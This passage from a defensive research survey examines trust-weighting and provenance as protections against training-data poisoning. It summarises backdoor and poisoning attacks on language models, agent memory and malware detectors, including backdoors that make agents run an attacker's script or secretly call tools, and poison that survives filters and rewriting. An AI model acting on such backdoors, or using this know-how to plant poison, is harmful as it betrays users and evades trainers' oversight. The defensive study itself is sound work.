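In this example, the gate triggers only when more than half of the attackers fake their trust. That may be acceptable for ordinary label flipping. If fakes make up 6 percent of the dataset and all survive a cut that keeps 70 percent of the data, they are about 9 percent of what remains. Krum left 15 percent poison in the earlier test on the wine data, so the blend would still be the better choice.

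Backdoors differ from other attacks because they need so few examples. If 1 percent of a dataset of 20,000 examples has faked trust, the attacker has 200 well-trusted poisoned examples, but the correlation has moved by only 0.01. Other attackers, who use crude poison and have low trust scores, help this attacker by making the scores look reliable. Zahn and colleagues did not test backdoors and list them as future work.

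The gate could also fail if all the attackers faked their trust, because it weights everyone equally when every v × r is above 0.35. The fakes in the test with disguised gradients scored at least 0.455. If all the honest contributors had passed too, the error would have been 26.1 percent instead of 9.0 percent. The gate did well in this test partly because 40 percent of the attackers hadn't faked anything.

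A trainer could compare q with trust within each source group as well as over the whole dataset. This would help if the poison from a few trusted accounts had unusual gradients, but not if the attacker had disguised the poison.

### When a trusted label carries the poison

An attacker doesn't need a false identity if he can fool whoever does the checking. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this on malware detectors in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026). Developers often train these detectors on publicly uploaded files that antivirus programs have labelled. If several programs agree on a label, a trainer would probably give it a high v.

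Antivirus programs rely partly on short, specific patterns in a file, whereas a trained detector uses features of the whole file. A small change to the file can therefore reverse the antivirus label while barely changing those features. A detector trained on that label then learns to misclassify similar files. An attacker can use this to make malware pass as harmless or a competitor's program look malicious.

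The researchers used 13 antivirus programs and eight kinds of detector. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and added up to 100 altered files for each. The table shows how often the detectors misclassified the unaltered targets.

| Altered files per target | Labels from Microsoft Defender only | Labels from all 13 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 56% |
| 10 | 80% | 70% |
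| 25 | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 98% | 92% |

Using 13 programs helped surprisingly little. A second program adds protection only if it fails in different cases from the first, and all 13 had similar weaknesses. A file also counted as malicious if any program flagged it, so the extra programs made it no harder to get a harmless file mislabelled.

The paper's figure of 0.06 percent of the training data covers only the 100 files altered for one target. The altered files for all 60 targets made up 3.7 percent. Separate tests with single targets suggest that the attack doesn't depend on the larger total. Five altered files were enough to make four of the eight detectors accept WannaCry, a well-known piece of malware, and 100 were enough for all eight.

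Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. The detectors' average score on clean files was 97.4 out of 100 before the attack and never fell by more than 0.15. Yang and colleagues also tried six defences that look for unusual examples or limit the effect of any part of the data. With labels from all 13 programs, the attack still succeeded against 82 to 87 percent of the targets.

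The researchers then tried VirusTotal, a real service with about 70 antivirus programs. After the changes, an average of 26 programs flagged each harmless file, up from none. Dataset builders often treat about 10 flags as enough to call a file malicious. For the malicious files, the average fell from 52 to 29, which is still far too many for a harmless label. The test therefore supports the claim that the attack can get harmless files labelled malicious, but not yet the reverse. In the training experiments, the researchers added the files themselves, so nobody knows how many would get past a real developer's checks.

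#### Limiting the damage

Yang and colleagues recommend recording whether a file came from the public or from a trusted collection, and treating antivirus labels as only one source of evidence. They also suggest running doubtful files in an isolated environment to see how the files behave. This is a better second check because changing a few bytes to fool a scanner doesn't change what the malware does.

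Another suggestion is to limit the number or weight of nearly identical files. By a rough estimate from the table, keeping only 5 of the 100 altered files for each target would lower the success rate from 92 to about 56 percent. That is a useful reduction, but the trainer would need other checks too.

None of these measures has been tested yet. Contributor records might help, since all the poison came through public uploads, but much of the new malware a detector needs to learn arrives the same way.

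### Evidence from agent memory

Two studies from 2026 measured trust scores in the stored memory of AI agents. Agents consult this memory when they answer questions, but doing so doesn't change their models' parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about training.

#### A limit on trust for each channel

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) first scored entries by how confident they sounded. False entries he wrote in a confident style got an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hesitant ones. Attackers can therefore control this score through their wording.

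Singh then set a maximum for each channel, such as web pages or the user's own messages:

reliability = the lower of (channel trust, confidence of the wording)

Hesitant wording can lower an entry's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the limit for its channel. In a simulation, four trusted entries supported the truth and an attacker added up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust of 0.2. None of the attacks succeeded, but a simple majority vote gave the wrong answer once there were 10 false entries.

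The protection worked against any number of false entries up to a channel trust of 0.5, and failed above about 0.55. This is because, with two possible answers, the formula multiplies the odds of an answer by t / (1 − t) for each entry of reliability t that supports it. At 0.5 this factor is 1, so any number of entries leaves the odds unchanged. At 0.55 it is 1.22, so enough false entries will outweigh the trusted ones. If the four trusted entries each have a reliability of 0.9, together they give odds of 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1. Overturning them takes 44 false entries at 0.55, or 22 at 0.6.

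The limit of 0.5 applies only when there are two possible answers. Singh's formula divides the remaining probability among the other answers, so with ten possible answers an entry starts to help its own claim at a reliability of 0.1.

Below the limit, an entry counts as evidence against its own claim, even if the claim is true. When Singh sent correct information through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent on average, and to 21 percent where there was a lot of conflicting information.

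Sample weights add up during training, so 50 poisoned examples with a weight of 0.2 have a total weight of 10, while four trusted examples with a weight of 1 have a total of only 4. A low weight per example won't stop an attacker who submits many examples, so the trainer also needs to cap the total weight of the channel they come from.

Singh found another weakness that does apply to training data. When the false information passed through a tool that the agent trusted, it took on the tool's high trust and every attack succeeded. Tracing the information back to its original channel restored the protection, but Singh only simulated this and assumed that the system knew each entry's true origin. Text copied from anonymous web pages could likewise gain high trust by being included in a respected dataset. The text's trust score should therefore reflect where it came from as well as who compiled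 the dataset.

#### What a correct provenance label is worth

*Utility Under Attack* measured how much a correct label helps. Its labels always gave the true channel, and the attacker couldn't change them. The attack added 360 plainly worded false statements, about 1.2 percent of the memory. A content filter that caught 83 percent of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the false statements, because they had no flaw other than being false.

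The attack lowered the agent's accuracy from 85.0 to 30.0 percent. Giving trust a high weight raised accuracy to 47.5 percent, recovering about a third of the loss. In this test, only the poisoned data was labelled untrusted.

The researcher then also marked harmless entries as untrusted. These made up almost a fifth of the memory, and none were needed for any answer. About 94 percent of the untrusted entries were now harmless, yet the same trust weight raised accuracy from 31.7 to 70.0 percent. Part of this gain came from removing irrelevant entries along with the poison, so it overstates the value of the label.

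But the same weight made the agent fail almost every question in the test described earlier, where the correct answers came through the untrusted channel. So even a completely accurate label of where something came from can help a lot, help a little or do great harm, depending on how much of the untrusted material is valuable. Trainers have to measure that on their own data.

### A test protocol

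Most experiments so far test one kind of attacker at one setting. A trainer can learn more by varying the attack and comparing the defence with simpler alternatives.

1. **Create realistic contributors.** Include honest newcomers and honest sources with unusual data, and give them the low scores they would really get. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that the source of a document identified the poison perfectly in their tests, and they therefore don't count any result from trust scores as evidence of detection.
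2. **Prepare two attacks.** One should lower overall accuracy, for example by flipping labels. The other should be a small backdoor or an attack on a few chosen inputs. Run both in an isolated copy of the pipeline.
3. **Vary how the attacker fakes trust.** The table below suggests some values. Keep the total amount of poison the same when changing the number of accounts, so that any difference comes from how the attacker divides it.
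4. **Train the alternatives on the same data.** These are a model with no defence and one with a content-only defence, such as Krum or an outlier filter, that discards as much data as the trust weights do. A third model should use the real trust scores, shuffled at random among the contributors. If it does as well as the defence, the trust scores aren't contributing anything.
5. **Repeat everything without poison.** This measures the cost of the defence, including how much weight honest newcomers lose.

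| What to vary | Suggested values | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the poison with faked trust | 0, 3, 10, 30, 60 and 100% | Whether the defence misses a few fakes, or fails when every attacker has them |
| Accounts that share the poison | 1, 10 and 100 | Whether splitting the poison avoids caps and similarity checks |
| Good contributions before the abuse | 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 | How much poison gets through before reputation falls |

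This gives 72 combinations for each attack. If the model is small, the trainer can run them all. If it is large, he can test the combinations on a small model first, then repeat the most damaging ones at full size. The alternatives that ignore trust don't need rerunning when the share of faked scores changes.

For each combination, the trainer should record ordinary accuracy, how often the attack succeeds and how much poison entered before the weights adjusted. *Utility Under Attack* also recommends reporting the share of normal accuracy that remains under attack. The attack's success rate alone can be misleading, because a model that has become useless may fail to do what the attacker wants. In the paper's main test, the undefended memory kept 35 percent of its normal accuracy and the defended one kept 56 percent.

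The results should come from the exact settings that the trainer plans to use. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests, padding the poison with shuffled words barely affected how well a filter ranked poison above clean text (it scored 0.953, where 1 is perfect). But at the cutoff in use, the filter went from missing none of the poison to missing 98.6 percent of it. Kumar and Sahaym also found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of such defences didn't report how much clean text the defence would reject at its chosen cutoff.

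An attacker will look for the weakest point, so the worst combination of test conditions matters more than the average. Showing that an attack rarely works takes many trials. If a backdoor fails in all 30 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a success.

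## Language models: when a few poisoned documents are enough

Most tests of trust weights poison a large share of a small dataset. ANML's tests, for example, use 30 percent wrong labels. These tests provide little evidence about whether trust weights can prevent backdoors in language models, where an attacker may need only a few hundred documents among many millions.

Flipped labels contradict the clean data. When some images of a 2 are labelled "7" and others "2", what the model learns depends on which group has more weight. But a backdoor's trigger is usually a phrase that no clean document contains, so adding clean text does little to teach the model that the phrase should have no effect.

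Overall damage to a language model does depend on the poisoned share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was roughly

Δ = C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. Halving the share divides the damage by 2ᵃ, so a lower trust weight always helps. A backdoor can work perfectly without any measurable damage of this kind.

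### About 250 documents at every size

Language models first learn from a huge collection of mostly web text, a stage called pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so they trained the largest model on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that number of tokens per parameter.

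The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in all.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. Perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 in all these models, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 100 documents, the researchers saw no successful attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. If success had depended on that share, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

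The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller dataset that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. There, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate.

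Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through the safety training that normally follows. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

### Later tests with other backdoors

*SilentCall* (2026) separately varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor made an AI agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. The number of examples again mattered more than their share, but more than 250 were needed.

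In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. This attack was harder because the backdoor had to survive the later training and make the agent download and run the attacker's script.

With 0.1 percent of the pretraining text poisoned and a file path containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts. The figure was 51.9 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

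But 250 documents produced no malicious commands at any size tested. The table shows some of the runs with less poison, using a string of rare punctuation marks as the trigger. It also includes one run at 0.1 percent for comparison.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Prompts with a malicious command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
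| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data predicts these results well. With 50,000 documents, the attack worked on 20.8 percent of prompts in the smaller model and 0.8 percent in the larger one. Each figure comes from a single run, though, and the success rate in three runs of the larger model at a 0.1 percent share ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 percent.

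The choice of poisoned examples matters too. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with different sets of poisoned examples drawn from the same pool. With the clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed, the attack's success rate ranged from 3 to 80 percent. A trainer who tests only random sets could badly underestimate a careful attacker. Treating 250, or any other number, as a safe limit would be unwise.

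### What a lower weight costs the attacker

Suppose that 250 documents at full weight are enough to install a backdoor, and that a document with weight w has w times the effect of a full-weight document. The attacker then needs 250/w documents. The table compares lowering weights with excluding untrusted sources and with capping each source at 10 documents, for a model that sees each document once.

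| Rule for untrusted sources | Poisoned documents needed | Sources needed | Effect on honest untrusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 250 | 1 | None |
| Weight 0.5 | 500 | 1 | Half the influence |
| Weight 0.1 | 2,500 | 1 | A tenth of the influence |
| Cap of 10 documents | 250 | 25 | Large sources lose most of their data |
| Weight 0.1 and cap of 10 | 2,500 | 250 | Both losses |
| Exclusion | No number is enough | None will do | All of it lost |

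Halving the weight doubles the number of documents the attacker needs, but writing them takes little effort if a program does it. With the cap, the attacker needs 25 sources, which are easy to create with sybil accounts. Excluding untrusted sources works until the attacker gains control of a trusted one.

The cap on each source has to be a number of documents, not a percentage of the data. Suppose the trainer lets each source supply up to 0.001 percent of the tokens. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so one source could add about 71 of them to the smallest model's training data and about 1,550 to the largest model's. The larger number is about six times what the attack needs.

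A trainer could instead set a single cap for all untrusted sources combined. Attacks using 100 poisoned documents failed in Souly and colleagues' tests, but staying below that number would mean accepting fewer than 100 documents from the whole untrusted web, which would exclude almost all of it.

#### What the calculation assumes about weights

The rule that a document at half weight counts as half a document is most plausible if the trainer samples the data once before training. With a weight of 0.4, an average of 100 of 250 poisoned documents would remain, and the attack would probably fail. Lower weights help against an attacker who has supplied just enough documents for the attack to work, but an attacker who expects them can supply 625, of which about 250 will remain.

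Scaling down the loss on low-trust documents may protect less than sampling fewer of them. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. If so, 250 half-weight documents spread over 250 steps might do more harm than 125 full-weight documents spread over 125 steps.

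The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, can also undo some of the scaling. AdamW, which Hu and colleagues used, divides each parameter's change by the recent size of its gradients. If only poisoned documents affect a parameter, halving their loss halves both the gradients and the divisor, so the change stays about the same. This could happen with parameters that represent a rare trigger word.

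Repeated exposure weakens the defence further. Ten passes over a document weighted at 0.1 give it the same total weight as one pass at full weight. A trainer who plans several passes should exclude the doubtful documents or count every repeat towards the cap.

### Poison that survives filtering and paraphrasing

A trainer might hope that content filters will remove the poison that trust weights let through. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested this with a fine-tuning attack that gives a model a hidden liking for a person, country or religion:

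1. They told one language model, the teacher, to love the target and to answer briefly.
2. The teacher answered ordinary requests from a public dataset of 52,000, such as a request to convert a temperature to Fahrenheit.
3. They deleted every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target, using about 100 search patterns and another language model as a judge.
4. They fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers, then asked 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often each model named the target.

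The attack worked even when the teacher and the fine-tuned model came from different companies. The researchers then tried 11 defences on the data. One used a judge that was given the exact attack method and target, and another rewrote every answer. The table shows how often two models named the target after training. The control removed 10 percent of the data at random.

| Model and target | Control | Informed judge | Every answer rewritten |
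|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |

Rewriting weakened the attack in all four cases, and by a lot in the last one, but never stopped it. The judge flagged at most 5.8 percent of the poisoned answers. The researchers suspect that models share associations between subtle patterns of wording and the target, and that these remain when the text is reworded. They did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

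The success of this attack depended on the share of poisoned answers in the dataset rather than their number. 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000. Lowering the weight of poisoned answers should therefore work better here than against the gibberish backdoor. Halving their weight would reduce their share from 40 to 25 percent.

But the datasets in the main experiments were entirely poisoned. If a whole fine-tuning dataset comes from one contributor, every example has the same trust weight, so weighting doesn't change the mix. The trainer can only decide whether to use the dataset, which makes its provenance important. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the trained model. When they asked the poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judge found something wrong every time,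 compared with 30 percent of the time for a clean model. The audits did much worse when a trigger controlled the behaviour.

Pretraining data can also teach a model something that the text doesn't contain. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wrote passages whose gradients pointed in the same direction as the gradient of a secret prompt and its response. Models with up to 1.4 billion parameters learned the response when these passages made up less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the data, so searching it for the response would find nothing. The researchers designed the method to help dataset owners detect unauthorised use, and it requires knowledge of the model's architecture.

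### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can switch on a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these examples alone, never answered in German.

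The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the effect came from adding the clean examples.

In the poisoned examples, German appears with both number lists and the name Michael, so the model could associate it with either. Clean examples in which number lists from other people appear without German lead it to associate German with the name. Clean data has this effect only if it resembles the poison but lacks the trigger. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the model no longer produced German.

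The effect also appeared in an image classifier. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". The model then classified 9.8 percent of the other digits as 7s when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that share to 60.5 percent.

#### Whether partial down-weighting is always safe

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

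L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)]

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Strength of the backdoor |
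|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 100,000 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |

If halving the weight of poisoned examples has the same effect as halving their number, it lowers the backdoor's strength from 0.76 to 0.62, but the backdoor still works.

Down-weighting poisoned examples can strengthen the attack if the trainer draws a fixed number of examples, because clean examples then replace some of the poisoned ones. Suppose the trainer draws 30,000 examples from a large pool that is 98 percent poisoned. With equal weights, the formula gives an attack strength of 0.30. Giving poisoned examples a weight of 0.1 raises the clean share of the draws from 2 to 17 percent and the attack strength to 0.74.

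In experiments by Clarke and colleagues with 30,000 training examples, the rate of German answers was 0 percent when all the examples were poisoned, but 58.7 percent when only 30 percent were poisoned. Partial down-weighting is therefore not always safe, though the danger is greatest when most of the data for a task is poisoned, as can happen when one contributor supplied nearly all of it. If poison is already rare, lowering its weight should weaken it. Clarke and colleagues varied the numbers of examples but did not test weights. Apart from the image classifier, they fine-tuned only two small language models.

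The result also suggests that verification can miss poisoned data. A reviewer who fine-tunes a model on a new contributor's data alone could find nothing wrong and assign a high v, because the backdoor would appear only after the trainer mixed that data with similar data from trusted contributors. Testing the mixture is better, but the reviewer would still have to guess the trigger.

### What web data reveals about its contributors

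A web page usually reaches the trainer with its address and the date a crawler (a program that collects pages) copied it. The domain in the address identifies the site, but often not who wrote the text.

Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of an image dataset by buying expired domains. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) names the dataset as LAION-400M, which lists some 400 million images, so the attacker would have controlled about 40,000 of them. That is 160 times the number of documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, although results for text may not carry over to images.

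Buying an old domain is less useful for poisoning large text collections such as FineWeb, which draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Trainers get the copy saved at the time of the crawl, so a new owner can change only copies saved after the purchase, and trainers can identify those by their crawl date.

An attacker may not need to own a domain, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where a stranger's text gets stored under the host site's address. They inserted poisoned comments into archived copies of pages, not live sites, and followed them through a typical data pipeline. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments, 71.9 percent of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters:

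0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training data would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. A trust weight of 0.5 would raise this to about 380,000, and a weight of 0.1 to 1.9 million. A program that posts comments automatically might reach the first two totals.

Scoring whole domains could help this attacker, because a comment on a respected news site would receive the site's high score. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, handling comments separately from the main text, lowering the weight of pages that let anyone post, and comparing copies from different dates to spot new comments.

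They did test what such poison does to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, using short texts that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1 percent of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's company 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the figures fell to 54.0 and 51.3 percent. Fine-tuning removed more of this bias from larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived better in them. Whether later training removes poison seems to depend on what the model learns from it.

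A record of the source also has to be hard to fake. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), an attacker added false articles to the news an AI system used to make forecasts. Accepting only the 2,000 most frequent publishers blocked articles from unknown domains, but when the attacker relabelled the same articles with the names of accepted publishers, 77 percent of the targeted forecasts flipped. The paper recommends verified domains or signed news feeds. A signature could tie a text to its author even on someone else's site, but only if the author signs it and the pipeline checks the signature before text extraction removes everything except the words.

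### Telling the model where the text came from

The trainer can also put each document's web address in front of it, so that the model can learn which kinds of text come from which sites. Testing whether this makes the model more resistant to poison requires planting a backdoor and measuring how often it works with and without the addresses, because faster learning or more correct answers aren't evidence of resistance.

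Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that such labels could do harm. In their experiment, the name Michael worked much like a source label, because it appeared on all the poisoned examples and none of the clean ones. When they removed the names from every example, the rate of German answers fell to 0 percent in all nine settings. An address that appears only on poisoned pages could similarly become a trigger, and the model might behave normally until a prompt included that address.

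Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising source tags before mixing data, but have not tested this. Doing so would not stop an attacker from writing their own trigger into the text. A trainer can still keep the source address in the provenance record and use it to weight the data without showing it to the model.

Nobody seems to have published a test of contributor reputation as a defence in language-model pretraining. Hu and colleagues mention giving anonymous web text less weight but did not try it. The closest experiments, such as those in *The Corroboration Illusion* and *Utility Under Attack*, concern text that a system looks up after training.

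A first test could use a fairly small model, because Souly and colleagues' attack worked about as well on their smallest model as on their larger ones. Researchers could spread 250, 500 or 2,500 poisoned documents among honest pages from little-known sites, then train separate models with a weight of 0.5, a weight of 0.1, a cap, and exclusion. They would also need to measure how much each model still learns from the honest pages.
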